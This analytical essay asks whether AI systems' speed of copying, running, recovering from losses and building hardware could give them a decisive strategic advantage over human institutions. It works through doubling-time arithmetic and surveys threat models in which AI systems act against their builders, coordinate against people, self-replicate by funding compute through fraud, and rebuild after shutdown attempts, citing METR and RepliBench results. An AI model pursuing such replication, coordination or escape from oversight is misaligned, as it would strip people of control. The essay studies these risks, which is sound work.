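# Speed asymmetry between AI systems and human institutions: does faster production and adaptation give machines a decisive advantage?

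## The claim and the terms it needs

Speed asymmetry is a difference in how fast two sides can act, grow, replace losses or adapt. In debates about artificial intelligence, one side is usually a set of AI systems, or whoever commands them, and the other is the people and institutions that might have to stop them. A trained AI model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, that a computer can copy exactly in minutes. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, and a legislature or defence ministry may need months or years to act on a new problem. Some writers conclude that the side with the machines could gain an irreversible lead.

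### The chain of argument

The argument has five steps. Machines multiply faster than people. They therefore also replace losses faster, so destroying a thousand of them causes a shorter setback than losing a thousand trained people. Machines also adapt faster, because a lesson that one copy learns can pass to all the others. Human institutions respond too slowly to interrupt any of this. The machines' lead therefore compounds until it is decisive.

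Any of these links can fail while the others hold. Copies of a model might multiply until there are no computers left to run them. A fleet of drones might be easy to replenish until its owner loses the only plant that makes the motors. Adaptation stalls wherever the only way to learn is a slow physical experiment. Governments that spend years on a gradual problem sometimes act within days once an attack is obvious. A lead can also grow for a long time without giving its holder power over anyone. The conclusion does not need every link, though. Fast replacement, for instance, matters only if somebody is destroying machines.

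### Four speeds

"Faster" can refer to at least four different quantities. Thinking speed is how quickly a running system takes in information and produces a decision or a design. Copying speed is how quickly one instance (a running copy of a model, which occupies computer hardware) becomes many. Building speed is how quickly a side can make physical things such as chips, factories and robots. Adapting speed is how quickly a side changes what it does after a failure or a surprise.

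The figures in circulation mostly describe thinking and copying. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of instances of a future model working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may hold such a model back. For example, suppose a new weapon takes ten days of thought and ninety days of waiting for parts and tests. Thinking a hundred times faster cuts the ten days to under three hours, but the whole project still takes about ninety days.

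The stages of producing AI also vary widely in speed. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but printing as many chips as the world already has would take far longer. They guess twelve months, based on how quickly the chip designer NVIDIA has doubled its revenue from AI chips, though this is a loose proxy because prices change as well as quantities. Building new chip factories takes years. On this account, the speed of adaptation depends on what has to change. Adjusting an existing model takes much less than three months, but a lesson that requires a new model has to wait for a training run, and one that requires new hardware takes longer still.

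The four speeds are still connected. Davidson and colleagues expect better AI to shorten the physical delays, for example by finding quicker ways to build a factory. How far a lead in thinking leads to a lead in building is an empirical question about particular industries, but people who make the argument often assume the answer.

### What counts as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). By his definition, a project or system has this advantage when its level of "technological and other advantages" is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He paired the term with the idea of a singleton. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading-group summary of the chapter, describes a singleton as a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems.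 An actor could have the advantage and choose not to use it to form a singleton.

That is a very high bar, and it changes over time. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It also suggests that domination may require safety from any existing or future attack. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, finds the original wording too vague to test. His working criterion is that the actor must be able, alone, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to develop. He adds that it must plausibly have the political will to do so. Bostrom treated ability and willingness as separate matters. Keeping them separate seems wiser here, since speed bears much more on what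 a side can do than on what it would choose to do.

A temporary lead does not meet the definition. Pimpale recounts that in the late 1940s and early 1950s, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers argued for a preventive war. Eisenhower recoiled at the expected number of dead, and Soviet bombers and missiles later ended the American advantage. Whether the United States could have dominated the world in those years is still open to dispute, but it did not make its lead permanent.

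Winning battles is not enough either. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, in which a far stronger state failed to impose the political outcome it wanted. Iraq fits only partly, because the United States did bring down the government it targeted, though it could not control what came afterwards. Mateusz also cites North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off outsiders who tried to make contact. This example is weaker evidence than the wars because, as Mateusz largely concedes, modern states have little to gain on the island and accept limits on the force they would use there.

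An AI system could have the power to do enormous harm without having the power to rule. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, calls this lesser power a "major strategic advantage", meaning an advantage large enough to threaten a global catastrophe with ten million deaths or more. An AI system might reach that level through skill in a single field, such as biological or cyber warfare, and might act early, despite poor odds, because it expects a rival system to act first. So even if nobody could achieve world domination, considerable danger would remain.

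### Who holds the advantage

A "decisive advantage" for machines can mean two different things. In one case, a state or a company uses obedient AI systems to overpower everybody else. In the other, AI systems act against the wishes of the people who built them. Amodei lists these as separate risks, "misuse for seizing power" and "autonomy risks". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts published opinion along similar lines. Adherents of what it calls the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to overwhelm its rivals. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the pace and extent of progress but expect humanity to lose control of the AI. Adherents of the third, the replacement doctrine, expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the military balance.

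Speed works differently in the two stories. If a government commands the machines, both sides depend on slow human institutions. The government has its own budgets, courts and chains of command, and its rivals may own similar machines. Some of the delay these institutions cause could disappear. Amodei worries that a handful of people could operate a drone army without needing anyone else to carry out their orders. But as long as people give the orders, the attacker's speed depends partly on how quickly those people make decisions.

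If AI systems act for themselves, human approval no longer slows them, but they have to act as one side to gain a decisive advantage. Grace observes that AI could surpass the rest of humanity in total capability and still hold no strategic advantage, because different parties would control different instances. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, answers that a balance of power among AI owners offers little protection if the systems are willing to coordinate with one another against people. This conditional claim is true, but Karnofsky assumes the coordination in order to ask what would follow from it. How fast AI systems can be copied does not settle whether separately trained and separately owned systems would coordinate.

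Evidence against one story can therefore fail to weaken the other. Mateusz doubts that the United States could soon build an AI that delivers world domination without unacceptable moral harm, but also holds that an AI system might take over or badly destabilise civilisation. Some cases combine the two stories. In one of Sotala's scenarios, a company follows its AI adviser so faithfully that the adviser is effectively in control.

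### From Bostrom to the present debate

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine better than people at designing machines might set off an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom asked whether one project could come out of such an explosion in control of everything. The answer depended on how far the leading project was ahead of the runner-up. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, the leading projects in some historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next ones. If the takeoff were sudden enough, a lead of that size would become an enormous difference in capability.

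The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a guest passage in the same summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread through sale, copying or imitation, and that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

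Karnofsky has since argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could win by force of numbers, starting from several hundred million copies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, treated the matter as a contest between states in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he called it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Expected takeoff times have also lengthened. Bostrom's fast scenario lasted minutes, hours or days, which Davidson and colleagues now consider very unlikely because computing power is limited and training runs take about three months. Pimpale argues that if takeoff takes months or years, several projects may go through it at the same time, making a decisive lead for any one of them less likely.

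By September 2026 both stories were part of ordinary politics. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, challenged Amodei's warnings about a Chinese lead by asking how a marginal advantage in models turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also count. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to override all of those. Others focus on the slowness of institutions. Gulf News' *Who controls AI rules?* reports UN Secretary-General António Guterres's complaint that AI is outpacing the collective ability to understand its risks and govern it. His complaint states the fourth link of the chain, but it is weak evidence because it is a political appeal and measures neither speed.

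### Growth during a delay

The appeal of the whole argument comes from exponential growth, and a short formula captures it. Let T be the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. Let R be the response time, which runs from the start of a threat to effective human action against it and so includes detection, decision and execution. If nothing hinders the quantity, then during the response time it grows by a factor of

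2^(R/T)

because R/T is the number of doublings that fit into the delay. With a delay of three months and a doubling time of a year, a quarter of a doubling fits, and the factor is 2^0.25, or about 1.19. With a doubling time of one week, thirteen doublings fit, and the factor is 8,192.

| Doubling time | Growth in a three-month delay | Growth in a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.19 | 2 |
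| Three months | 2 | 16 |
| One month | 8 | 4,096 |
| One week | 8,192 | about 4.5 quadrillion |

The value of a quick response depends on the same ratio of delay to doubling time, T. If a quantity doubles weekly, halving a three-month delay cuts its growth during the delay from a factor of 8,192 to about 91. If it doubles yearly, the factor only falls from 1.19 to 1.09, and a few months of committee meetings make little difference by themselves. The claim that machines grow exponentially and institutions are slow therefore means very little without a value of T for a particular quantity, such as copies, chips, robots or weapons.

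The same rule applies to leads. If two sides grow along the same curve and one is six months ahead, it is 2^(6/12), or about 1.4 times, as large when the doubling time is a year, and 64 times as large when the doubling time is a month. Aschenbrenner's "mere months" could therefore be decisive if the doubling time is a month, but would be hardly noticeable if it is a year. In both cases, the ratio stays the same over time. Amadori and colleagues describe a belief, common among adherents of the dominance doctrine, that the gap between leader and followers can only grow once AI does the research. But the ratio grows only if the leader's doubling time shrinks with each round of progress or the leader holds the others back. Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly 50 per cent chance that software improvements alone would sustain that kind of acceleration, leaving aside regulation and conflict.

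The formula also omits losses and the opponent's growth. A stock of machines that doubles every year does not grow if an opponent destroys half of it every year. If the other side's quantity doubles in time S, the ratio between the two changes by a factor of 2^(R/T − R/S). The starting sizes also matter a great deal. A machine force that starts at a thousandth of its rival's size and doubles every six months needs about ten years to draw level if the rival doubles every year.

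The growth in the table also has no ceiling, so the last cell reaches the quadrillions. Real growth slows when a resource runs short, and for AI models the first shortage is hardware. The number of copies of a model's files can double in minutes, but the number of running instances stops rising once the available computers are full. After that, it can grow only as fast as owners add hardware or find ways to run each instance on less of it.

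## Running, copying and recovering from losses

A large language model generates text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, a computer passes numbers through the model's weights, and engineers measure this work in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. To start an instance of the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips called accelerators and gives the model a task.

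V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for any one token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*. At one byte per weight, the file takes up 1.6 terabytes, which a link carrying 100 gigabits a second can move in about two minutes. The file would also fill the memory of twenty H100s, a widely used NVIDIA accelerator with 80 gigabytes each. Once those chips hold the weights, they can serve many instances together, since each instance adds only a record of its own work. An extra instance therefore takes little extra memory until the group of chips is full, and the next one needs another twenty chips.

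### How fast one instance works

*GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5*, by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produces 52 tokens a second in its highest reasoning setting and that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 produces 79. Astra's rate is about 2,340 words a minute. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. People write more slowly than they read. The 168,000 volunteers in Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes* averaged 52 words a minute, and they were only transcribing sentences, not composing them. One Astra instance can write about 114,000 words in 49 minutes, and a person would need a full eight-hour day to read them.

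OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs the company's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed, for a small group of customers. A smaller model had already passed 1,000 tokens a second in February, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026). AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, expects superintelligent systems at the end of 2027 to think at 500 words a second, which it counts as 50 times human speed. Ultrafast's 750 tokens are about 560 words, so a model well short of superintelligence can already exceed that speed.

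Output speed overstates how fast work gets done, because much of what these models write is intermediate reasoning. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its index of tests, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000. Astra still averaged 19.1 minutes per index task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)*. Waiting for the outside world adds more time. OpenAI reports that its researchers used to start experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, and that Ultrafast lets them fit several rounds into a working day. That is a real gain, but OpenAI sells Ultrafast and gives no measurements.

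Instances can also work longer hours than people. An instance that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, 4.2 times the standard 40-hour working week. Astra also writes about ten times as fast as a person reads, so supervising one such instance by reading everything it writes would take about 41 full-time readers.

Running AI instances faster leaves less hardware for running more of them. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, Willison (2026) noted that it cost six times the normal price, so a buyer with a fixed budget can run fewer instances in fast mode than at normal speed. Headline figures that multiply the highest speed by the largest number of copies are therefore too high, because they count the same chips twice.

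### How many can run at once

Nobody publishes a count of running instances, so researchers estimate it from hardware. The most careful public attempt is *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. It starts with the computing power OpenAI had available for running models, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, and combines this with statistics on ChatGPT use to estimate a median output of 19 trillion tokens a day. At Astra's 52 tokens a second, that would be about four million streams of text running at once.

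Converting tokens into an equivalent number of workers is harder, and Epoch AI tried two methods. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, they produce about 240,000 tokens a day, and OpenAI's output equals that of 80 million people. The second method used software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million people. The combined estimate had a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These figures apply only to tasks the models can already do.

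*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026), one individual's estimate from March 2026, gives almost the same number, 6.8 million, but for the whole world. The match is a coincidence, because the two estimates define a worker differently. 01.me assigns each digital employee 57.6 million output tokens a month, about twelve times what Epoch AI's thinking-speed method assigns to a person. The choice of definition can change the number of "AI workers" in 2026 tenfold, even with the same number of chips.

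The hardware is better documented. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The total therefore grew about seventeenfold in two years, doubling about every six months. If each instance keeps needing the same amount of compute, the maximum number of instances doubles at that pace too. For the growth of an AI workforce, T is therefore nearer to six months than to the two minutes it takes to copy the weights.

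It is doubtful that even six months can last. Frontier developers have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says the overall build-out would have to accelerate for scaling to continue, when spending on it is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

### Several hundred million copies

The best-known estimate of an AI population is Karnofsky's, at several hundred million copies. It relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever has just trained a human-level system already owns or rents enough hardware to run a very large number of copies.

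Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that forecasts AI from the computing power of brains. In a footnote to the Cold Takes post, he assumes that the system takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years) or about 300 million copies for one year. He compares this number of copies with 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He treats it as only a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it.

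The calculation also assumes that human-level ability arrives as a single system around 2036, and that each copy does the work of one remote worker. He set the compute needed to run a copy at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and the compute needed for training at ten times her central estimate of what would be available by 2036. He calls the exercise illustrative, and says that her central assumptions would make the population larger, but later.

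The answer depends entirely on the two inputs:

| Computing to train (FLOP) | Computing to run one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | about 300 million |
| 10^30 | 10^13 | about 3 billion |
| 10^27 | 10^14 | about 300,000 |
| 10^27 | 10^13 | about 3 million |

Later data suggest that Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run a model was, if anything, too high. A model needs about two FLOP per active weight for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active weights and generates 78.1 tokens a second, so it uses about 8 × 10^12 FLOP per second, a thirteenth of Karnofsky's figure. Part of this reduction is lost in practice if, as Epoch AI assumes, chips running models achieve only 5 to 30 per cent of their rated speed.

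The training figure is the less certain of the two. If human-level ability takes much less than 10^30 FLOP, proportionally less hardware is left over afterwards, as the lower half of the table shows. If it does take 10^30, the hardware does not exist yet. At the rate Epoch AI assumed for running models, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 would need about 75 years to do that much arithmetic. If the fleet quadrupled every year, it could do it in one year a little over three years later, but few industries have kept up such growth at this size. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a detailed critique of Karnofsky's post, estimates that 10^30 FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion in 2021, a tenth of the world's annual output, so prices have to fall a long way before anybody trains such a system.

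### Fewer and dearer workers

A more damaging objection is that the first systems to match top experts might do so only at great expense per task, because reasoning models get better answers by computing for longer on each question. In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, Greenblatt supposes that a company has $15 million worth of computing an hour, an expert costs $300 an hour, and the AI costs ten times as much for the same work. The company could then run 5,000 AIs at a time. Since each works about four times as many hours as a person, they would equal about 20,000 people, less than one ten-thousandth of the number in Karnofsky's estimate.

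List prices in 2026 are far below the $3,000 an hour in Greenblatt's case. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens, so an instance that writes without pause at 52 tokens a second costs about $9.40 an hour, excluding the text it reads. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, or $5.7 million an hour. At Astra's list price, that would buy roughly 600,000 instances running around the clock, which together would work as many hours as 2.5 million people. OpenAI's true cost is probably below the list price, but it also needs much of its hardware for research and training.

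The objection is about the price at which a system first replaces top experts. Astra does not replace them across the board, so the low price of running today's models does not refute it. Current prices do show that strong models need not be extremely expensive to run. Greenblatt also expected any scarcity to be short. With efficiency improving fiftyfold a year, 20,000 human equivalents would become a million within a year, and he later commented that the expensive phase might last three months or less.

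Even a population of 20,000, tiny beside the world's workforce, could double the effort going into AI research. *Counting AGIs* estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of human researchers are behind recent AI progress.

Large numbers of AI copies can also be hard to use. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* describes a manager at a trading firm who suddenly receives a million new staff and needs job descriptions and a hierarchy before they can do anything. Products other than software still need physical prototypes, customer trials and regulatory approval. The paper acknowledges that research may split easily into parallel tasks and that AI supervisors could manage AI workers. It calls Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but expresses doubt that the conclusion depends on hundreds of millions of copies. That doubt seems right. Karnofsky's estimate helps show that the number of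 copies need not limit what AI systems can do, but it is much less useful as a forecast of how many there will be.

### Losing software and losing hardware

A machine workforce can recover much faster from losing its running instances than from losing every copy of the model's weights. If a fault or an opponent stops the instances but leaves the chips intact, the operator can restart them within minutes from a single surviving copy of the weights. Each restarted instance has every skill the model had before, but loses whatever it had learned during its task and had not saved. If no copy survives, the owner has to train the model again, which takes months even with all the hardware in place.

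Destroyed chips return only as fast as factories make replacements and technicians install them. Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators, each running ten instances, for a million in total. An attack destroys half the accelerators, and 500,000 instances stop. The operator still has the weights, but there is nowhere to run the missing copies. If it can install 5,000 accelerators a month, the recovery takes

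50,000 ÷ 5,000 = 10 months.

After three months, the AI system has 65,000 accelerators and 650,000 instances. If the opponent can destroy another 5,000 accelerators every month, the total never rises above half of what it was before the losses. The calculation does not depend on how fast the software copies itself.

More efficient software could shorten the recovery. Greenblatt cites a small model, GPT-4o mini, that was about a hundred times cheaper to run than GPT-4 and came out roughly a year and a half later, though he acknowledges that he picked a striking case. If costs kept falling at that pace, the damaged operator would be running a million instances again after about two months, with 60,000 accelerators. But a rival that had the same software and had kept all its hardware would have gained just as much, so relative to that rival the setback would still last ten months.

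The replacement rate is the most important factor in the example, and for the largest companies it can be much higher than 5,000 accelerators a month. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI added about 113,000 H100-equivalents a month on average in 2025. At that rate, it could replace 50,000 lost accelerators in about two weeks, but only if the attack didn't also disrupt its suppliers, buildings or electricity.

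### Replacing people

A trained person cannot be backed up, and spending more does little to shorten the decades of upbringing and training that each one needs. The world's population grows by a little under 1 per cent a year, and at that rate would take about 80 years to double.

The calculation for accelerators also works for a profession. Among 100,000 engineers with 35-year careers, evenly spread by age, about 2,860 retire each year and as many graduates replace them. If a disaster kills half the profession and the number of graduates stays the same, replacing the missing half takes 35 years. If universities double their intake at once and training takes eight years, recovery takes about 17 years, compared with ten months for the machine operator in the example.

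This comparison makes people look more fragile than they are, since societies rarely wait for a new generation to replace lost workers. Retired engineers return, technicians take on harder work and people in related fields retrain within months. Machines recover faster from a given proportional loss, but they may be much easier to lose in large numbers. An attack that destroys half of a country's accelerators might hit a few dozen buildings, while killing half of its engineers would take a catastrophe.

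### Networks that came back

Criminal botnets, networks of infected computers that obey a remote operator, offer some evidence on recovery. In October 2020, Microsoft reported that it and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified behind a botnet called TrickBot. The criminals had set up 59 of those 128 as replacements during the operation, and TrickBot survived. In January 2021, police in eight countries seized the servers of another botnet, Emotet. That November, security researchers saw Emotet spreading again, with TrickBot's help.

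In both cases the authorities removed servers, but criminals kept most of the skills and program code. They didn't have to manufacture hardware, because botnets run on other people's computers. These are therefore examples of software loss in conditions that favoured recovery. Even so, Emotet was gone for ten months. Copying the program took no time, but rebuilding the network meant infecting machines again. Botnets are also a poor guide to how a frontier model would spread, since an ordinary home computer cannot hold a model the size of V4 Pro.

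In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR considered whether AI systems could sustain a population of copies by themselves, earning money to pay for computing and run more copies. It found no decisive barrier to growth on a large scale. METR estimated that such systems would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of one common kind of email fraud. At the 2026 list price, $300 million a year would pay for only about 3,700 instances of GPT-6 Astra running nonstop, though cheaper models would allow more. METR was describing what might be possible for future systems and did not measure any actual growth.

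The UK AI Security Institute has since tested some of the component skills. In its *RepliBench* study (2025), the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time, given ten attempts, on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The institute concluded that models at the time posed no credible threat of self-replication. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that success rates on such tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. These results show that the skills are improving quickly, but the tests took place in simplified, controlled settings and don't measure how fast a population of AI copies would grow while people tried to stop it. Such a population would also have to compete for chips with paying customers, whose budgets are hundreds of times larger.

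## Machines that build machines

Once AI instances fill every available computer, a machine workforce can grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. Today people do most of the work of producing that hardware, including mining copper, pouring concrete, assembling servers and repairing the machines that make the parts. If robots under AI direction could do all of these jobs, factories could produce the robots and equipment for more factories. Writers on the subject use the term "industrial explosion" for the growth that might follow.

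### Why people limit growth today

A workshop with ten machines and ten operators gains little from buying ten more machines unless it also hires. The same is true of a country, whose workforce grows slowly however much its factories produce. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, treats it as the main limit on growth in physical production. He notes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody would be free to staff them.

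If the workshop could also build the robots that operate its machines, ten machines and ten robots could become twenty of each, and then forty. As long as materials and energy last, the larger workshop doubles as quickly as the smaller one did. This growth needs no inventions beyond the robots. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude from growth theory that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. Much of the debate about AI concentrates instead on systems that design better systems.

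### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) divides such an explosion into three stages. They describe it as a rough research note, and the evidence is thinner for each successive stage.

| Stage | Estimated pace | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | About ten times today's output, as a single gain | Productivity gaps between average and top workers and firms |
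| Autonomous factories | Doubling in about a year at first | Output and capital of existing factories; price of robots |
| Very small machines | Doubling in days or weeks | Reproduction of flies and rats; extrapolated learning curves |

While people still do the manual work, AI systems could watch through phone cameras, advise each worker in real time and plan whole projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could rise about tenfold. They multiply three gains: twice the output from each worker, three times the output from better-run firms, and twice as many manual workers once AI has taken over office jobs. The product is 12, which they round down. But this probably counts some of the same improvement twice, because good workers are part of what makes a firm productive. Twice as many workers sharing the same machines would also produce less than twice as much.

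In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from the technical series behind his article, Binder estimates a much smaller gain from better management. A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He assumes AI could close roughly a third of such gaps, so better management would raise output by about a sixth, whereas Davidson and Hadshar assume it would triple output. A tenfold gain therefore looks high. Whatever its size, the gain would come only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

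Further growth would have to come from robots. A network of factories could reproduce itself by making the parts for one another's machines, even if no single robot could copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar think such a network would double in about a year with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour, although their appendix gives a less precise "few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

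They expect the pace to rise with experience. By one estimate they use, costs across the whole economy halve with every three doublings of production. If robots follow the same curve, and each halving of their cost also halves their doubling time, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. There are then 512 times as many robots, and the next doubling takes six and a half weeks. If the series continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, an earlier report by Davidson, lists such impossible results among the standard objections to models of explosive growth. The learning curve has to flatten at some point, but the objection does not establish when.

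The estimate for very small machines comes from biology. Small organisms usually reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for absorbing material relative to their weight. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar set bacteria aside as perhaps too simple to rebuild an economy and estimate a doubling time of days or weeks. They first called this an upper bound on speed, but Davidson agreed in the comments on *The Industrial Explosion* that the term was wrong. The true limit could be faster if engineers can outdo evolution, or slower if fruit flies lack abilities the job requires.

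Fruit flies show that something with a brain can copy itself within days, but a fly eats food that other organisms have made, and it produces only more flies. An industrial system has to start from ore and energy and produce mines, chips and power stations. Nobody has built a small machine that reproduces this way, so nobody can measure its cost or output.

Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolate the learning curve to the point where robots run short of energy. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 10^14 robots as efficient as human bodies, roughly a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. Growth to that scale would cut the doubling time to a few days on their cautious assumption, a few hours on their middle one, and less than a second on their most aggressive one. We can learn little about real machines from results that vary this much, some of which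 are physically absurd.

### Capital that reproduces itself

The one-year estimate for autonomous factories has a firmer basis. Davidson and Hadshar ask how long existing factories take to produce as much value as they are worth. They measure production by value added, a factory's sales minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. For US manufacturing in 2022, they put value added at $2.6 billion and physical capital at $5.4 billion.

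Both figures should be in trillions. Official data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) put manufacturing value added that year at $2,668 billion. The capital figure also makes sense only in trillions, since *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from Binder's series, counts about $27 trillion of private equipment and structures in the whole US economy. Simple division then gives

5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years.

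This would be the doubling time if new machines sat in a warehouse until their value matched that of the original stock. If each machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the stock grows continuously at 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 48 per cent a year. The doubling time is then

0.693 × 5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 1.4 years,

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

Davidson and Hadshar adjust the two-year figure in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and human labour makes up about half the cost of producing capital goods, which robots would reduce but not eliminate. But autonomous plants could run day and night, and better management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a year or less. Much of the reduction from two years to one therefore depends on their judgement of how well AI would run a factory.

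The calculation also leaves out wear. If a tenth of the capital needs replacing each year, net growth falls to 38 per cent and the doubling time rises from 1.4 to 1.8 years. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson adds that the estimate assumes owners reinvest everything. If they reinvested only 20 per cent, as they do today, doubling would take five times as long. The manufacturing figures also omit the capital in the power stations, mines and railways that factories depend on. Including it requires a model of the whole supply chain.

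### Binder's model of a whole economy

Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, built such a model from US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 edition covers 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry uses. Binder assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost, but no other new technology. He argues that such AI could also operate robots.

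The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy of this kind can grow. Let x be a list of every industry's yearly output. At maximum growth, with nobody consuming anything, all of it goes to three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here A gives the materials and services that each unit of output uses up, D the equipment that wears out, and K the stock of equipment and buildings that each unit requires. The solution is the largest growth rate, g, at which all industries can expand together without running short of one another's products.

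Suppose a toy economy has two industries, machinery and electricity. Making $1 of machinery a year takes $1 of installed machinery and 20 cents of electricity. Making $1 of electricity a year takes $4 of installed machinery, so 20 cents of electricity takes 80 cents' worth. Each dollar of annual machinery output therefore requires $1.80 of installed machinery in total. If nothing wears out and all new machinery goes into expansion, the economy grows at 1 ÷ 1.8, or 56 per cent a year, and doubles in about 15 months. Leaving out the machinery needed to generate electricity would give a doubling time of about eight months.

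Using the full tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double in roughly a year if it reinvested all its output. If it reinvested half and people consumed the rest, both the economy and the flow of goods to people would double every 20 months. Full reinvestment suits a wartime economy, or machines acting for themselves, better than a country whose government has to keep voters content.

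The technical version in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* shows that the economy's doubling time depends heavily on how many hours plants run. With construction delays and costlier mining included, it is 1.2 years if plants run at an emergency pace and nine months if they never stop. The price of robots and computing matters much less. Even if both cost ten times as much as Binder expects, and plants keep their present hours, the economy doubles in just over two years.

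Raw materials slow his economy without stopping it. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so it can become much more expensive before overall growth suffers. Copper is one of the harder materials to supply. In an economy five times today's size, miners would have to dig poorer ores and use about twice as much equipment per tonne of metal, though aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil would run short after the economy had grown about fourfold. Without any fossil fuels, the economy would take closer to two years than one to double at today's costs.

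Binder also thinks a robot economy could improve on the methods of 2017 by doing without offices, using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and returning to older techniques that took more labour but less machinery. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he estimates that such changes could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, but warns that several inputs are very uncertain.

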